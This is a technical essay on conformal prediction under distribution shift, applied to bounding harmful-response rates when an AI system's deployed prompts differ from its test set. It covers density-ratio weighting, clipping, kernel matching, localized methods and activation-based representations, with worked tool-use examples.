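Suppose the evaluator estimates that 40% of deployed prompts involve tools when the true share is 50%. The estimated weights are 4 for tool-use prompts and 0.67 for ordinary ones, instead of 5 and 0.56. The mean absolute error is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.11 = 0.2. The bound subtracts half of that, 0.1, from the 95% target, so it guarantees only 85% coverage.

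The actual loss in this case is much smaller. No kind of prompt is more than 1.25 times as common in the real mix as in the estimated one, so at most 1.25 × 5% = 6.25% of new prompts exceed the threshold. The bound is nearly tight when the estimate misses a rare group that has become common. Suppose file-deletion requests make up 0.1% of test prompts and 5% of deployment prompts, and the evaluator overlooks this and gives every prompt a weight of 1. The bound allows a loss of up to 4.9 points. If every deletion request exceeds the threshold, the share of prompts above it rises from 5% to about 9.7%, a loss of 4.7 points.

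An evaluator can't compute the bound, because it contains the true ratio. But the bound does show that the errors to worry about are the ones that hide a risky group.

### Doubly robust calibration

A good model of the outcomes can make up for bad weights. Suppose the evaluator predicts, for each prompt, the severity that the response has a 5% chance of exceeding, and scores each response by its actual severity minus this prediction. If the predictions are right, every prompt has a 5% chance of a score above zero. Reweighting the prompts doesn't change that 5%, so the threshold comes out near zero even if the weights are wrong.

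Lei and Candès prove that, under some regularity conditions, coverage approaches its target as the data grow if either the weights or the predicted quantiles converge to the truth. Statisticians call this double robustness. If the quantiles are accurate, coverage is also approximately right for nearly every individual input. An evaluator who uses raw severity as the score doesn't get this protection, because using raw severity amounts to predicting the same quantile for every prompt.

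Lei and Candès developed the method for medical and social trials, where the people who received a treatment may differ from the whole population. In eight simulated settings with 10 or 100 features, their intervals had almost exactly the intended 95% coverage. But these shifts were easy because everyone had between a 25% and a 50% chance of treatment, which meant no correct weight was more than twice another.

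Later variants by Qiu and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues bound the coverage error by the product of the two estimation errors, as Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) report in *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression*, so the coverage error is very small when both estimation errors are small. In AI tests, both may well be large at once, because the evaluator has little data for either estimate on kinds of prompts that were rare in the test.

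### Fitting a threshold without estimating the ratio

Joshi and colleagues avoid estimating the ratio. Their method, LR-QR, fits a threshold function h(x) that can differ between inputs. It chooses h from a fixed class of functions, along with a scaling number $\beta$, to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[\ell_\alpha(h(X), V)\big] + \lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}_P\big[\beta^2 h(X)^2\big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\beta h(X)\big]\Big).$$

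The first term is the pinball loss, a standard tool for estimating quantiles. At an alpha of 5%, it adds 0.95 for each unit by which a score V exceeds the threshold and 0.05 for each unit by which it falls short. The part in brackets equals the mean squared distance between $\beta h$ and the true ratio w, apart from a constant, because averaging h over deployed inputs gives the same result as averaging w times h over tested inputs. The evaluator can therefore move the threshold function towards the ratio using two averages, neither of which contains the ratio.

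At the minimum, a small change to h in any direction leaves the objective unchanged. If w belongs to the class, it is one of these directions, and the resulting equation gives the coverage on deployed inputs. The penalty contributes a nonnegative term, so with unlimited data the coverage is at least $1-\alpha$.

If the class does not contain w, the possible loss is the root-mean-square distance from w to the class. In the tool-use example, a class that allows separate thresholds for ordinary and tool-use prompts contains w, so the distance is zero. If the class contains only constant thresholds, the distance is 1.33, and the bound is too loose to give any guarantee. Finite data adds error terms that shrink as the samples grow, but these terms involve unknown constants, so the evaluator can't calculate them for a safety report.

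The main test used RxRx1, a set of microscope images of cells that had each received one of 1,339 genetic treatments. Lighting and other conditions varied between the laboratory experiments that produced the images. Joshi and colleagues treated each of 14 experiments in turn as the deployed population and used the other 13 for calibration, with a target coverage of 90%. Their threshold function was linear in an image classifier's internal representation. For any rival method that needed a density ratio, they estimated it with a logistic regression trained on the same representation.

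| Method | Average distance from 90% coverage (points) |
|---|---|
| LR-QR | 1.56 |
| Doubly robust method of Yang and colleagues | 2.62 |
| Weighted, with classifier odds | 4.03 |
| Worst case over a range of shifts | 5.25 |
| Unweighted | 5.36 |

Weighting with classifier odds removed only a quarter of the unweighted error. Estimated weights worked about as well as the true ones in the airfoil experiment of Tibshirani and colleagues, but weights are likely to be much harder to estimate for images and prompts than for data with five features.

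### Clipping large weights

When a density ratio has no upper limit, a few tested inputs can largely determine the threshold. Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, cap the weights at a number B as part of the fitting step, whereas others had capped them after estimation. This makes the estimate more stable and lets them prove how accurate it is.

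Capping removes weight from the inputs whose share has grown most. The amount removed is

$$\Delta_B = \mathbb{E}_P\big[\max(w(X)-B,\,0)\big] = 1-\mathbb{E}_P\big[\min(w(X),B)\big].$$

The second form lets the evaluator estimate it as 1 minus the average fitted weight of a sample of tested inputs. The evaluator then raises the target coverage by this amount plus a small margin for estimation error. If the fitted class contains the true ratio, average coverage is at least $1-\alpha$. With enough tests, a similar result holds with high probability for one particular test set, along with an upper limit on how far coverage overshoots. The required number of tests grows roughly with the square of B but doesn't depend on how extreme the true weights are. If the class is wrong, the guarantee weakens by an amount the evaluator can't estimate.

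Wang and Goel give an example in which tested inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and the density ratio is $1/(2\sqrt{x})$. The squared weights have an infinite average, so ordinary weighting is unstable. In this example, $\Delta_B$ is $1/(4B)$. With $B = 25$, that is 0.01, so the evaluator would aim for 96% plus the margin instead of 95%.

The correction must be smaller than alpha, which is a serious limit for rare harms. In the same example, an alpha of 5% requires B above 5, but an alpha of 0.1% requires B above 250 and much more data. The correction can also be far larger than the error it corrects. In the tool-use example, capping the weight of 5 at 4 gives a $\Delta_B$ of 10 points, so the evaluator would have to aim for 105% coverage, which makes the threshold infinite. Yet the capped weights correspond to a mix with 44% tool use instead of 50%, so even without the correction, at most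 5.6% of new prompts would exceed the threshold, compared with the 5% target.

Wang and Goel tested the method on iWildCam, a collection of 203,029 wildlife photographs of 182 species. In each of 30 trials, they calibrated on 20 camera locations and checked coverage on 20 new ones, with a target of 80%. Unweighted conformal prediction averaged well below the target. Ordinary weighting, LR-QR and clipping all averaged close to 80%, and clipping varied least between trials. With the cap B set to 40 or 80, however, the clipped method's coverage also fell below the target. A cap that high apparently lets the estimate overfit, and choosing the cap is difficult because cross-validation can give very different results on different splits of the data.

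### Keeping only the inputs that overlap

*KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) uses kernel mean matching, which chooses a weight for each tested input without a formula for the ratio. A kernel measures how similar two inputs are and implicitly represents each input as a long list of features. The method picks weights, each between 0 and a cap, that bring the weighted average of the tested inputs' features as close as possible to the average of the deployed inputs' features. The remaining gap is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

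Their theorem bounds the coverage error, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the outcomes of the tests, by

$$C \cdot \text{MMD} + 2\varepsilon + \frac{5+\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}},$$

where C and $\varepsilon$ describe how well the kernel can represent the way scores depend on inputs. The formula shows the trade-off between matching the deployed mix and keeping a large effective sample size. It isn't usable as a guarantee at realistic sizes. With the effective sample size of 360 from the tool-use example and $\delta$ at 5%, the last term alone is 33 percentage points. Reducing it to one point would take an effective sample size of nearly 390,000.

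The selective version also gives each deployed input a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much to include it. The method drops deployed inputs that the tested ones can't match, while keeping at least a minimum share, and then recomputes the weights for the rest. The coverage claim applies only to the inputs it keeps.

Laghuvarapu and colleagues tried this on five collections of drug-like molecules. In each collection, the deployed set was the 15% of molecules farthest from the centre, and the selective version kept half of these. The table shows the gap between actual and target coverage in percentage points, averaged over targets from 50% to 90%.

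| Dataset | Unweighted | Classifier odds | Kernel matching | Kernel matching with selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMES | 16.6 | 10.2 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Tox21 | 40.9 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| BBB-Martins | 42.4 | 39.6 | 31.9 | 21.3 |
| hERG | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| HIV | 18.5 | 29.7 | 8.7 | 1.3 |

On the HIV data, coverage was worse with classifier weights than with no weights. The paper's main result is a coverage gap 55% smaller than that of CoDrugKDE, an earlier method that estimates the two densities separately. Much of that improvement comes from dropping half of the molecules. Without this selection, kernel matching reduces the gap by only about 19% compared with CoDrugKDE, averaged over the five datasets. On BBB-Martins, coverage was off by 21 points even for the molecules the method kept, so overlap in the chosen representation doesn't ensure that the weights are right.

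### Re-estimating the ratio as prompts arrive

Users' prompts keep changing, so a ratio estimated in March may be wrong by June. *CoFact* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) continuously updates the estimate for a system that removes false claims from a language model's answers.

They build on a method by Mohri and Hashimoto, which splits each answer into claims, gives each claim a factuality score and deletes those below a threshold. People have marked each claim in the calibration set true or false, and an answer's score is the lowest threshold that removes all its false claims. The conformal threshold then limits the probability that a new filtered answer contains any false claim.

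This filter is sensitive to changes in its inputs. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) calibrated it on claims generated by GPT-4 and applied it to claims from a different distribution on three benchmarks. Factuality could fall below the target, especially when the target was high. Some ways of scoring claims were less affected by the change, but the filter then kept much less useful content.

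CoFact maintains a pool of ratio estimators, each covering a different stretch of time, and combines them as each new prompt arrives. Each estimator is a logistic model on features of the prompt and answer, which can come from a neural network. CoFact then reweights the calibration answers with the combined estimate and computes a new threshold. It does this without learning whether its last prediction was right, which many earlier online methods need to know to adjust the threshold. This suits chatbots because nobody checks most of their answers.

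Hu and colleagues prove that the average error rate approaches alpha as the numbers of rounds and calibration answers grow, assuming the density ratio stays below a fixed limit. They report that CoFact outperformed exchangeability-based methods on two established benchmarks and on WildChat+, a new dataset of real user prompts with model answers and factuality labels.

The guarantee applies to the average error rate over time. With an alpha of 5% and 1,000 prompts, all 50 permitted errors could fall within 100 prompts on a new topic, so half of the answers on that topic would contain a false claim. CoFact also assumes that the same prompt and answer always have the same probability of containing a false claim. This assumption fails for facts that change, such as who holds an office, because an answer that was true at calibration can later become false.

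### What each method gives up

| Method | What the evaluator gives up |
|---|---|
| Classifier odds | Exactness, by an amount that depends on the unknown ratio |
| Doubly robust calibration | Exactness with finite data, and any protection if both models are wrong |
| LR-QR | Exactness, by an amount that depends on the chosen class of functions |
| Clipping | Sharpness, because the higher target raises the threshold |
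| Selective kernel matching | The deployed inputs it drops, and exactness for the rest |
| CoFact | Exactness, and any claim about a particular prompt or week |

Clipping gives evaluators of language models the most useful form of guarantee, because they can estimate part of the error and add it to the target. It is a poor choice when a large share of traffic has moved to inputs with high weights, as in the tool-use example. LR-QR seems better in that case, if the evaluator can name features that capture the shift.

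None of these methods is ready for rare harms. LR-QR's average error of 1.56 points is tolerable when alpha is 10%, but at an alpha of 0.1%, undercoverage of that size would make the real failure rate more than sixteen times the accepted rate.

### What unlabelled inputs cannot reveal

All of these methods assume that outcomes for a given input have not changed, and ungraded inputs cannot confirm this, however many there are. In the earlier example of simulated and live tools, the prompts look the same whether or not the live tools make the model behave worse. A method that uses only prompts must therefore return the same threshold in both cases, and a threshold high enough for the worse case is higher than necessary for the other.

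Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove a result of this kind for classifiers that must reach their target coverage within each true class. They construct two deployed populations with identical inputs. In the first, one class occurs only among inputs where the classifier assigns it a high probability, while in the second it also occurs among inputs where the classifier assigns it a low probability. Any method without labels from the deployed population gives the same prediction sets in both. To reach the target coverage in the second population, it must include the class in the sets for the low-probability cases, which makes those sets larger than necessary in the first. The result also holds for randomised methods and with unlimited unlabelled data. It does not apply if covariate shift, or another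 known link between test and deployment, narrows down the possible populations.

In one experiment, Han and colleagues calibrated an action-recognition model on one video dataset and applied it to another, with a target coverage of 90%. Actual coverage was 50% overall and zero for the worst class. Using the first dataset to set a separate threshold for each class did not help.

Their remedy is to label some deployed examples of every class and set each threshold from those. To have finite thresholds for all K classes with joint confidence $1-\delta$, the evaluator needs at least

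$$\frac{\ln(\delta/2K)}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

labels per class, rounded up. With 60 classes, 90% coverage and 95% confidence, this is 74 per class, or 4,440 in total. With 79 labels per class, just above that minimum, the prediction sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary class-by-class calibration on the same labels, which lacks the joint guarantee. With 149 labels per class they were still 2.25 times as large. To estimate every threshold to within $\varepsilon$, the number of labels per class must grow in proportion to $\log K/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the error takes four times as many.

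Random sampling requires many labels to find enough examples of rare classes. If a class makes up 1% of deployed inputs, finding 74 examples takes about 7,400 labels on average. In a simulation with 345 classes whose frequencies differed by up to a factor of ten, over 31,000 random labels left 59% of the thresholds infinite.

An evaluator who needs only one threshold for the whole deployed mix needs far fewer samples. At an alpha of 5%, the worst score among 59 randomly chosen and graded deployed responses is a valid threshold with 95% confidence. This method requires no weights and no assumption about how deployment differs from the test, but the deployed mix and the model's behaviour must stay the same afterwards.

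## Guarantees for inputs close to a given one

A density ratio compares two populations, the inputs in the test and the inputs users send. In the tool-use example, every tested tool-use prompt has a weight of 5, whether the next user asks for the weather or wants to delete a folder. An evaluator who wants to know how the model will behave on one particular new prompt, or on prompts like it, can instead use similarity weights, which decrease with the distance between a tested input and the new one. A tested file-deletion request then counts heavily for a new file-deletion request and very little for a weather query.

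Density-ratio weights and weights based on distance from the new input are easy to confuse because both fit into the same formula for a weighted threshold. But the coverage theorem of Tibshirani and colleagues requires the weights to equal the density ratio. Distance-based weights generally don't, so they need separate guarantees.

### Why coverage at every input is impossible

Ideally, coverage would be 95% at every prompt, not only on average. Vovk proved in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) that no method can achieve this usefully without assumptions about how outcomes vary between inputs. Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman published a closely related result in 2014.

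1. Pick a prompt that makes up one in a billion of the population. The chance that it appears among 999 random test prompts is about one in a million.
2. Imagine a second world that is identical except that the response to this prompt always has severity S, where S can be any number, however high.
3. In the second world, a method with 95% coverage at every prompt must give this prompt a threshold of at least S for at least 95% of test sets.
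4. The evaluator can tell the two worlds apart only if the prompt is in the test, which almost never happens. So in the first world, too, the threshold must be at least S for 94.9999% of test sets.
5. This holds for every S, so the threshold must be infinite about 95% of the time, even if the model behaves perfectly well on this prompt.

Vovk's theorem concerns inputs that have zero probability of recurring exactly. For these inputs, if the outcome can take only a few values, each value must be in the prediction set with probability at least 95%. For a judge with five possible scores, the set would contain at least 4.75 of them on average. Vovk also notes an exception for inputs that recur often, because the evaluator can compute a threshold from the repeats alone. This might work for a prompt like "hello", but most prompts recur too rarely.

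Step 2 would fail if similar prompts were known to have similar outcomes. Statisticians often assume this kind of smoothness, and coverage at each input can then approach its target as the number of tests grows. The assumption is doubtful for language models, since Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. Asking only for the average severity at a given prompt doesn't avoid the problem. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for the mean and median outcome.

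*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) considers the weaker requirement of 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude way to meet it is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. If at most 0.5% of all prompts exceed their limits, a 10% group that contains all of these prompts has a failure rate of at most 5%. With 999 tests, this leaves 4 scores above the threshold instead of 49. For groups as small as 1%, the overall target becomes 99.95%, and a finite threshold requires at least 1,999 tests.

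Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better than this crude one, because "every group" includes groups nobody would think to name, such as the exact set of prompts on which the limit fails. Better guarantees are possible if the evaluator restricts the groups.

### Groups chosen in advance

The simplest option is to set a separate threshold for each group, as already described for medical prompts. This is called Mondrian conformal prediction, and it requires groups that don't overlap. Vovk allows a group to depend on the outcome as well as the input, and each group can have its own alpha. For example, an evaluator might accept an alpha of 5% for questions about films but only 1% for questions about medicines.

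An evaluator can also use a separate threshold for each kind of prompt instead of density ratios. In the tool-use example with alpha at 2%, 17 of the 900 ordinary test prompts score above their threshold, and 1 of the 99 tool-use prompts scores above its own. Each kind has at least 98% coverage, so any mix of the two does as well, and the evaluator doesn't need to know how much of the deployed traffic involves tools. The distribution of prompts within each kind must still be the same in deployment as in testing.

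Real groups overlap, because one prompt can be medical, written in Spanish and in need of a search engine. Giving each combination its own threshold soon exhausts the data. Ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 combinations, more than the 999 tests. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, solve this by treating each group as a possible shift in the mix of inputs. They choose a class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions and look for a threshold t(x) that satisfies

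$$\mathbb{E}\Big[f(X_{n+1})\big(\mathbf{1}\{V_{n+1} \le t(X_{n+1})\} - (1-\alpha)\big)\Big] = 0 \quad \text{for all } f \in \mathcal{F}.$$

The indicator equals 1 when the new score is within its limit and 0 otherwise, and f sets how much each input counts. If f is 1 everywhere, the equation is ordinary marginal coverage. If f is 1 for medical prompts and 0 for others, it is coverage for medical prompts. If f is the density ratio of a new population, it is coverage in that population. A class that contained every function would require coverage at every input, which is impossible. The exact guarantee applies to classes made of all weighted sums of a fixed number of features, such as ten group labels.

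Gibbs and colleagues fit the threshold as a function from this same class by minimising the pinball loss, the quantile-fitting loss that LR-QR also uses. The fit includes the new input with a trial value for its unknown score, and the method accepts the trial value if it is at or below the fitted threshold. At the minimum, a small change to the threshold in the direction of any f leaves the total loss unchanged, so, apart from ties, the f-weighted share of the n+1 inputs whose scores exceed the threshold is exactly alpha. Because the new input enters the fit in the same way as the others, exchangeability implies that this equality also holds for the new input on average.

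Coverage is then at least $1-\alpha$ under every non-negative f in the class, for any number of tests. Unlike LR-QR, which uses a log of deployed prompts to adapt to one shift, this method needs no log, but it protects only against shifts that the evaluator included in the class.

Adding groups can make the thresholds too conservative. With continuous scores, coverage for a group can exceed its target by up to the number of groups divided by (n+1) times the group's share of the population. With 999 tests and a group that makes up 10% of the population, this limit is 3 percentage points for three groups. For 20 groups it is 20 points, which has no effect when the target is 95%, because coverage cannot exceed 100%. A randomised version meets the target exactly. An earlier method by Jung and colleagues leaves the new input out of the fit, which can push coverage below the target. In simulations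 with one feature for every 10 or 20 tests, its coverage was noticeably too low.

An evaluator who wants guarantees near any given input might choose a class that contains a bump centred on every possible input. Such a class has no fixed number of features, and exact coverage is again impossible. The fitted threshold could pass through every score, including any trial value, so the limit would be infinite. Gibbs and colleagues therefore add a penalty that keeps the threshold function smooth. Coverage then misses its target by an amount that depends on f, which they can estimate from the data. In a simulated example, their estimates closely matched the actual coverage around two chosen points. An evaluator could then report, for example, that estimated coverage near a certain kind of prompt is about 91%, against a target of 95%.

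### Weighting tested inputs by similarity

Guan (2021), in *Localized Conformal Prediction*, builds the neighbourhood around each new input as it arrives. A function H(x, x') measures similarity. It equals 1 when the two inputs are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Tested input i receives the share

$$p_i = \frac{H(X_{n+1}, X_i)}{H(X_{n+1}, X_1) + \cdots + H(X_{n+1}, X_n) + 1},$$

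where the 1 is the new input's similarity to itself, and infinity again stands in for its score. The obvious next step is to take the $1-\alpha$ quantile of the weighted scores as the threshold. Guan shows that this can fail even on average over all inputs.

In an example adapted from Guan to prompts, a plain request makes up 19/39 of the population, about 49%, and always gets a severity of 0. Each of 20 unusual variations makes up 1/39 and always gets a severity above 0. Similarity is 1 between each variation and the plain request, and 0 between different variations. A new variation then has 19 plain neighbours for every neighbour of its own kind. With a large test, scores of 0 get about 95% of the weight, so the threshold for 95% coverage is at or barely above 0, and nearly every variation exceeds it. Overall coverage is about 49%, and with more variations it can be arbitrarily low.

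Guan corrects this by adjusting the quantile level. For a candidate level, the method computes a local threshold for each of the n+1 inputs, using that input's neighbours. It then picks the lowest level at which at least $1-\alpha$ of the inputs are within their thresholds. Each of the n+1 inputs is equally likely to be the new one, so marginal coverage is at least $1-\alpha$. Coverage near a particular input is still guaranteed only under smoothness assumptions.

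### Using a random centre

Hore and Barber (2023) explain in *Conformal prediction with local weights* why the unadjusted method fails. When the weights are centred on the new input, the 95% guarantee applies to a tested input drawn at random from its neighbourhood instead of the new input itself. In the example, a random neighbour of a variation is almost always the plain request, which a threshold of 0 covers.

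Their method, randomly localized conformal prediction, reverses the roles.

1. Choose a similarity function H(x, ·) that is a probability density around each input x, such as a bell curve or a uniform distribution over a ball.
2. For the new input, draw a random point $\tilde{x}$ from $H(X_{n+1}, \cdot)$.
3. Weight each tested input by $H(X_i, \tilde{x})$, and the new one by $H(X_{n+1}, \tilde{x})$.
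4. Compute the weighted threshold as usual, with the new input's share at infinity.

Because the centre $\tilde{x}$ is drawn at random, the similarity weights act as density ratios. Given the drawn $\tilde{x}$, the new input is distributed like a tested input reweighted by $H(\cdot, \tilde{x})$. This is a covariate shift with an exactly known ratio, so the theorem of Tibshirani and colleagues applies. It guarantees coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ for each centre, and therefore also on average over centres.

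In the example, the random centre for a new variation is equally likely to be the variation itself or the plain request. Variations carry about 36% of the weight in the first case and 92% in the second. Both are far above 5%, so the threshold rises well above 0.

Hore and Barber also prove a guarantee for neighbourhoods that needs no smoothness assumption about outcomes. If H is uniform over a ball of radius h, then coverage for new inputs inside any larger ball of radius r is at least $1-\alpha$ minus the fraction of that ball's inputs that lie within 2h of its edge. Inputs near the edge are a problem because their weights can come from tests outside the ball. If the inputs are spread evenly in d dimensions, the fraction is

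$$1-\left(1-\frac{2h}{r}\right)^d.$$

To keep this loss to one percentage point in two dimensions, h must be about r/400, so the small ball holds roughly 6 in a million of the inputs in the larger one. An alpha of 5% requires at least 19 tests in the small ball, which means about three million in the larger one. In ten dimensions, the fraction would be about $10^{-33}$, and no test set could be large enough.

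A similar result covers populations that differ from the tested one. With the same uniform H, the loss is at most h times the steepest slope of the density ratio. The evaluator doesn't need to estimate the ratio but has to assume that it changes slowly between neighbouring inputs.

Coverage in experiments was much better than these bounds suggest. In simulations with 2,000 tests, up to 50 dimensions and a target of 90%, Hore and Barber measured coverage separately for the half of inputs nearest the centre and the outer half, giving each method an effective sample size of 50. Except in the lowest dimensions, their method was about one percentage point off target on each half, and Guan's was about three points off. They also predicted the age of 4,177 abalones, a kind of mollusc, from sex and body measurements. With all three prediction models they tried, their method's coverage was roughly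 equal for males, females and infants, while Guan's was very unequal with some of the models. These groups are large, however, and good coverage on half the population is only weak evidence of good coverage near one input.

Because the centre is random, the same prompt can get a different limit each time, and an evaluator who redraws the centre until they get a limit they like loses the guarantee. The method also needs a numerical representation of the prompt, because there is no natural way to add random noise to a sentence.

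### Fixed weights and total variation distance

When smoothness is only approximate, it helps to know how much coverage an imperfect match can cost. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give a bound for weights $w_i$ between 0 and 1 that the evaluator fixes before seeing the data. The new input gets a weight of 1. Let Z be the sequence of tested and new input-outcome pairs, and let $Z^i$ be the same sequence with pair i and the new pair swapped. Then

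$$\text{coverage} \ge 1-\alpha-\frac{\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\, d_{TV}(Z, Z^i)}{1+\sum_{i=1}^n w_i},$$

where $d_{TV}$ is the total variation distance. If the pairs are independent, each distance in the sum is at most $2d_i-d_i^2$, where $d_i$ is the distance between the distributions of tested pair i and the new pair.

Suppose an evaluator has 500 tests of the current model, each with a $d_i$ of 1%, and 499 tests of an older version, each with a $d_i$ of 10%. With equal weights, the bound allows coverage to fall by up to 10.5 percentage points. Reducing the weight of the older tests to 0.1 lowers this to 3.5 points, and dropping them lowers it to 2.0. If the data are exchangeable, all the distances are zero, so the bound allows no loss of coverage with any fixed weights. In data on Australian electricity use, giving more weight to recent observations kept coverage near its 90% target during a long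 period when the unweighted method fell far below it.

The evaluator can't compute this bound from ungraded prompts, because the distances depend on the outcomes as well as the prompts. The bound also holds if Z contains only the scores, which can make the distances much smaller, but estimating them requires graded responses from deployment.

The theorem also requires fixed weights. It doesn't apply to the example of the 20 variations, because the weights there depend on which prompts happened to arrive. All prompts in that example come independently from one population, so every distance is zero and the bound would allow no loss of coverage, but unadjusted similarity weights gave only 49% coverage.

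An evaluator can validly use the theorem with similarity weights by treating all the prompts, including the new one, as fixed, so that only the responses are random. Weights computed from the prompts are then constants, and $d_i$ becomes the distance between the score distributions at tested prompt i and at the new prompt. The result is a claim about one particular prompt, with an explicit smoothness assumption. In the example, the plain request and a variation never get the same score, so their distance is 1 and the bound allows a loss of about 95 points. The same happens with a model that always gives the same response to a given prompt, since the distance between two prompts is then 1 unless their scores are equal.

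Even small distances matter for rare harms. If harm occurs once in 100,000 responses to the tested neighbours and once in 100 responses to the new prompt, the distance for a yes-or-no outcome is only about one percentage point. With alpha at 1%, the bound on the failure rate would be about 3%.

Barber and Tibshirani (2025), in *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*, place standard, density-ratio, fixed-weight and randomly localized methods in one framework. Each method treats part of the information about the data as known and assumes a probability distribution for the rest. That distribution is exactly right when the density ratio is known or the centre is random, but it may be only approximately right with fixed weights, where the total variation term bounds the resulting loss of coverage.

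### How many neighbours a threshold needs

An evaluator can reduce these distances by using only very close neighbours, but this can leave too few tests. With equal weights, the neighbours alone must meet the minimum of 1/alpha − 1 tests, so an alpha of 1% needs at least 99 neighbours. With 98, the new input's share at infinity is 1/99, or 1.01%, which exceeds alpha, so the threshold is infinite.

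In the running example, the 99 tool-use prompts are just enough for a finite threshold at an alpha of 1%. Any narrower neighbourhood within tool use, such as requests to delete files, has too few prompts.

This limit also applies when the weights are unequal. If the new input has a weight of 1, the neighbours' weights must add up to at least 99 for the threshold to be finite. With a bell-curve similarity function, a neighbour one bandwidth away has a weight of 0.61, so it takes 164 such neighbours. At two bandwidths, it takes 732. If the weights instead decay over time, with each test counting 1% less than the one after it and the latest having a weight of 0.99, their total approaches 99 but never reaches it, so the threshold is infinite however many tests there are.

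With 999 tests, the 99 nearest neighbours are about a tenth of the test set, so they may not be close to the new input. The table assumes that the tested inputs are spread evenly through a ball centred on the new input.

| Dimensions | Radius that contains a tenth of the tests, as a share of the full radius | Total tests needed to halve that radius and keep 99 neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | about 2,000 |
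| 2 | 32% | about 4,000 |
| 10 | 79% | about 1 million |
| 100 | 98% | about $10^{33}$ |

Real prompts are not spread evenly and may vary mainly along a few directions, which would make the problem less severe. But how close the neighbours are still depends on the representation, and the evaluator can't tell from the prompts alone whether the chosen representation places prompts with similar outcomes close together.

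An evaluator who knows which kind of prompt matters can test more prompts of that kind. At an alpha of 1%, 99 file-deletion requests sampled from real traffic would give that group a finite threshold without any smoothness assumption. Covering ten such groups would take 990 tests, about as many as the original test contained.

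## Using activation similarity to weight test results

Density ratios and similarity weights both require comparing prompts, and raw text is a poor basis for comparison. "List the files in this folder" and "delete the files in this folder" differ by one word but carry very different risks. Evaluators therefore convert each prompt into a list of numbers, called a representation, and compare the representations. A representation can be a sentence embedding, which a separate network computes from the text, or it can come from the tested model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing the prompt.

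Activations are attractive because they show how the tested model itself processes a prompt. A prompt affects a language model's next-word probabilities only through the model's activations, so two prompts with identical activations throughout the network would get the same distribution of responses. In practice, an evaluator keeps only a small part of these activations, such as those of one layer at the last word of the prompt, and prompts that differ in important ways can have similar activations there.

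### When a representation can replace the prompt

Let $\varphi(x)$ be the representation of prompt x. The proof of weighted conformal prediction uses only pairs of an input and a score, so $\varphi(x)$ can serve as the input, provided that covariate shift holds for the representation. Given the representation, scores must have the same distribution in tests and deployment:

$$P_{\text{test}}\big(V \le t \mid \varphi(X)=z\big) = P_{\text{deployed}}\big(V \le t \mid \varphi(X)=z\big) \quad \text{for all } t \text{ and } z.$$

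If this condition holds, the guarantee of Tibshirani and colleagues applies with the density ratio of the representations as the weight. That ratio is the average of the prompts' own density ratios w(x) over all tested prompts that share the representation:

$$v(z) = \mathbb{E}_P\big[w(X) \mid \varphi(X)=z\big].$$

The cost of violating the condition is easy to calculate when covariate shift holds for the prompts themselves. Fix a threshold, and let f(x) be the probability that the response to prompt x exceeds it. The true rate after release is the average of w(X)f(X) over the test population, while the weights v predict the average of v(φ(X))f(X). The difference is

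$$\text{true rate} - \text{predicted rate} = \mathbb{E}_P\Big[\text{Cov}_P\big(w(X), f(X) \mid \varphi(X)\big)\Big].$$

The covariance is between failure probability and density ratio among prompts that share a representation. It is zero if these prompts all have the same failure probability, which means the representation has kept everything that affects the score. It is also zero if they all have the same density ratio, because the mix of prompts within the group then stays the same after release. The predicted failure rate is too low if the prompts that become more common after release also fail more often than others in the group.

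### When a representation merges two kinds of prompt

Suppose the model fails on 1% of requests to list files and on 50% of requests to delete them. Listing requests outnumber deletion requests 99 to 1 in the test, but after release the two are equally common. The representation maps both kinds of request to the same point.

Every prompt now has the same representation in both populations, so the density ratio is 1 everywhere and weighting has no effect. The predicted failure rate is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 50%, or about 1.5%. The actual rate is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 50% = 25.5%, which is 17 times as high.

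The usual diagnostics would not reveal the problem. A classifier trained on these representations can't distinguish tested prompts from deployed ones, and the effective sample size is the full 999, so both results look like evidence that the test matches deployment.

With a representation that separated the two kinds, listing requests would have a weight of 0.505 and deletion requests a weight of 50. The weighted estimate would then be correct on average, but it would depend mostly on about ten deletion requests, and the effective sample size would fall to about 40. A new deletion request would carry nearly 5% of the total weight, so its threshold would be infinite at any alpha below that share. The merged representation avoids these problems only because it doesn't show the change.

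The condition, the covariance formula and this example are original derivations, not published results, but they agree with earlier work on a related problem. Many researchers have trained classifiers on labelled data from one population for use in another, often by learning a representation in which the two populations look alike. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, point out that covariate shift can hold for the inputs but fail for the representation. For it to hold under every possible shift, the representation must be invertible, meaning that no two inputs have the same representation. The covariance formula shows that a coarser representation may be enough for a particular shift.

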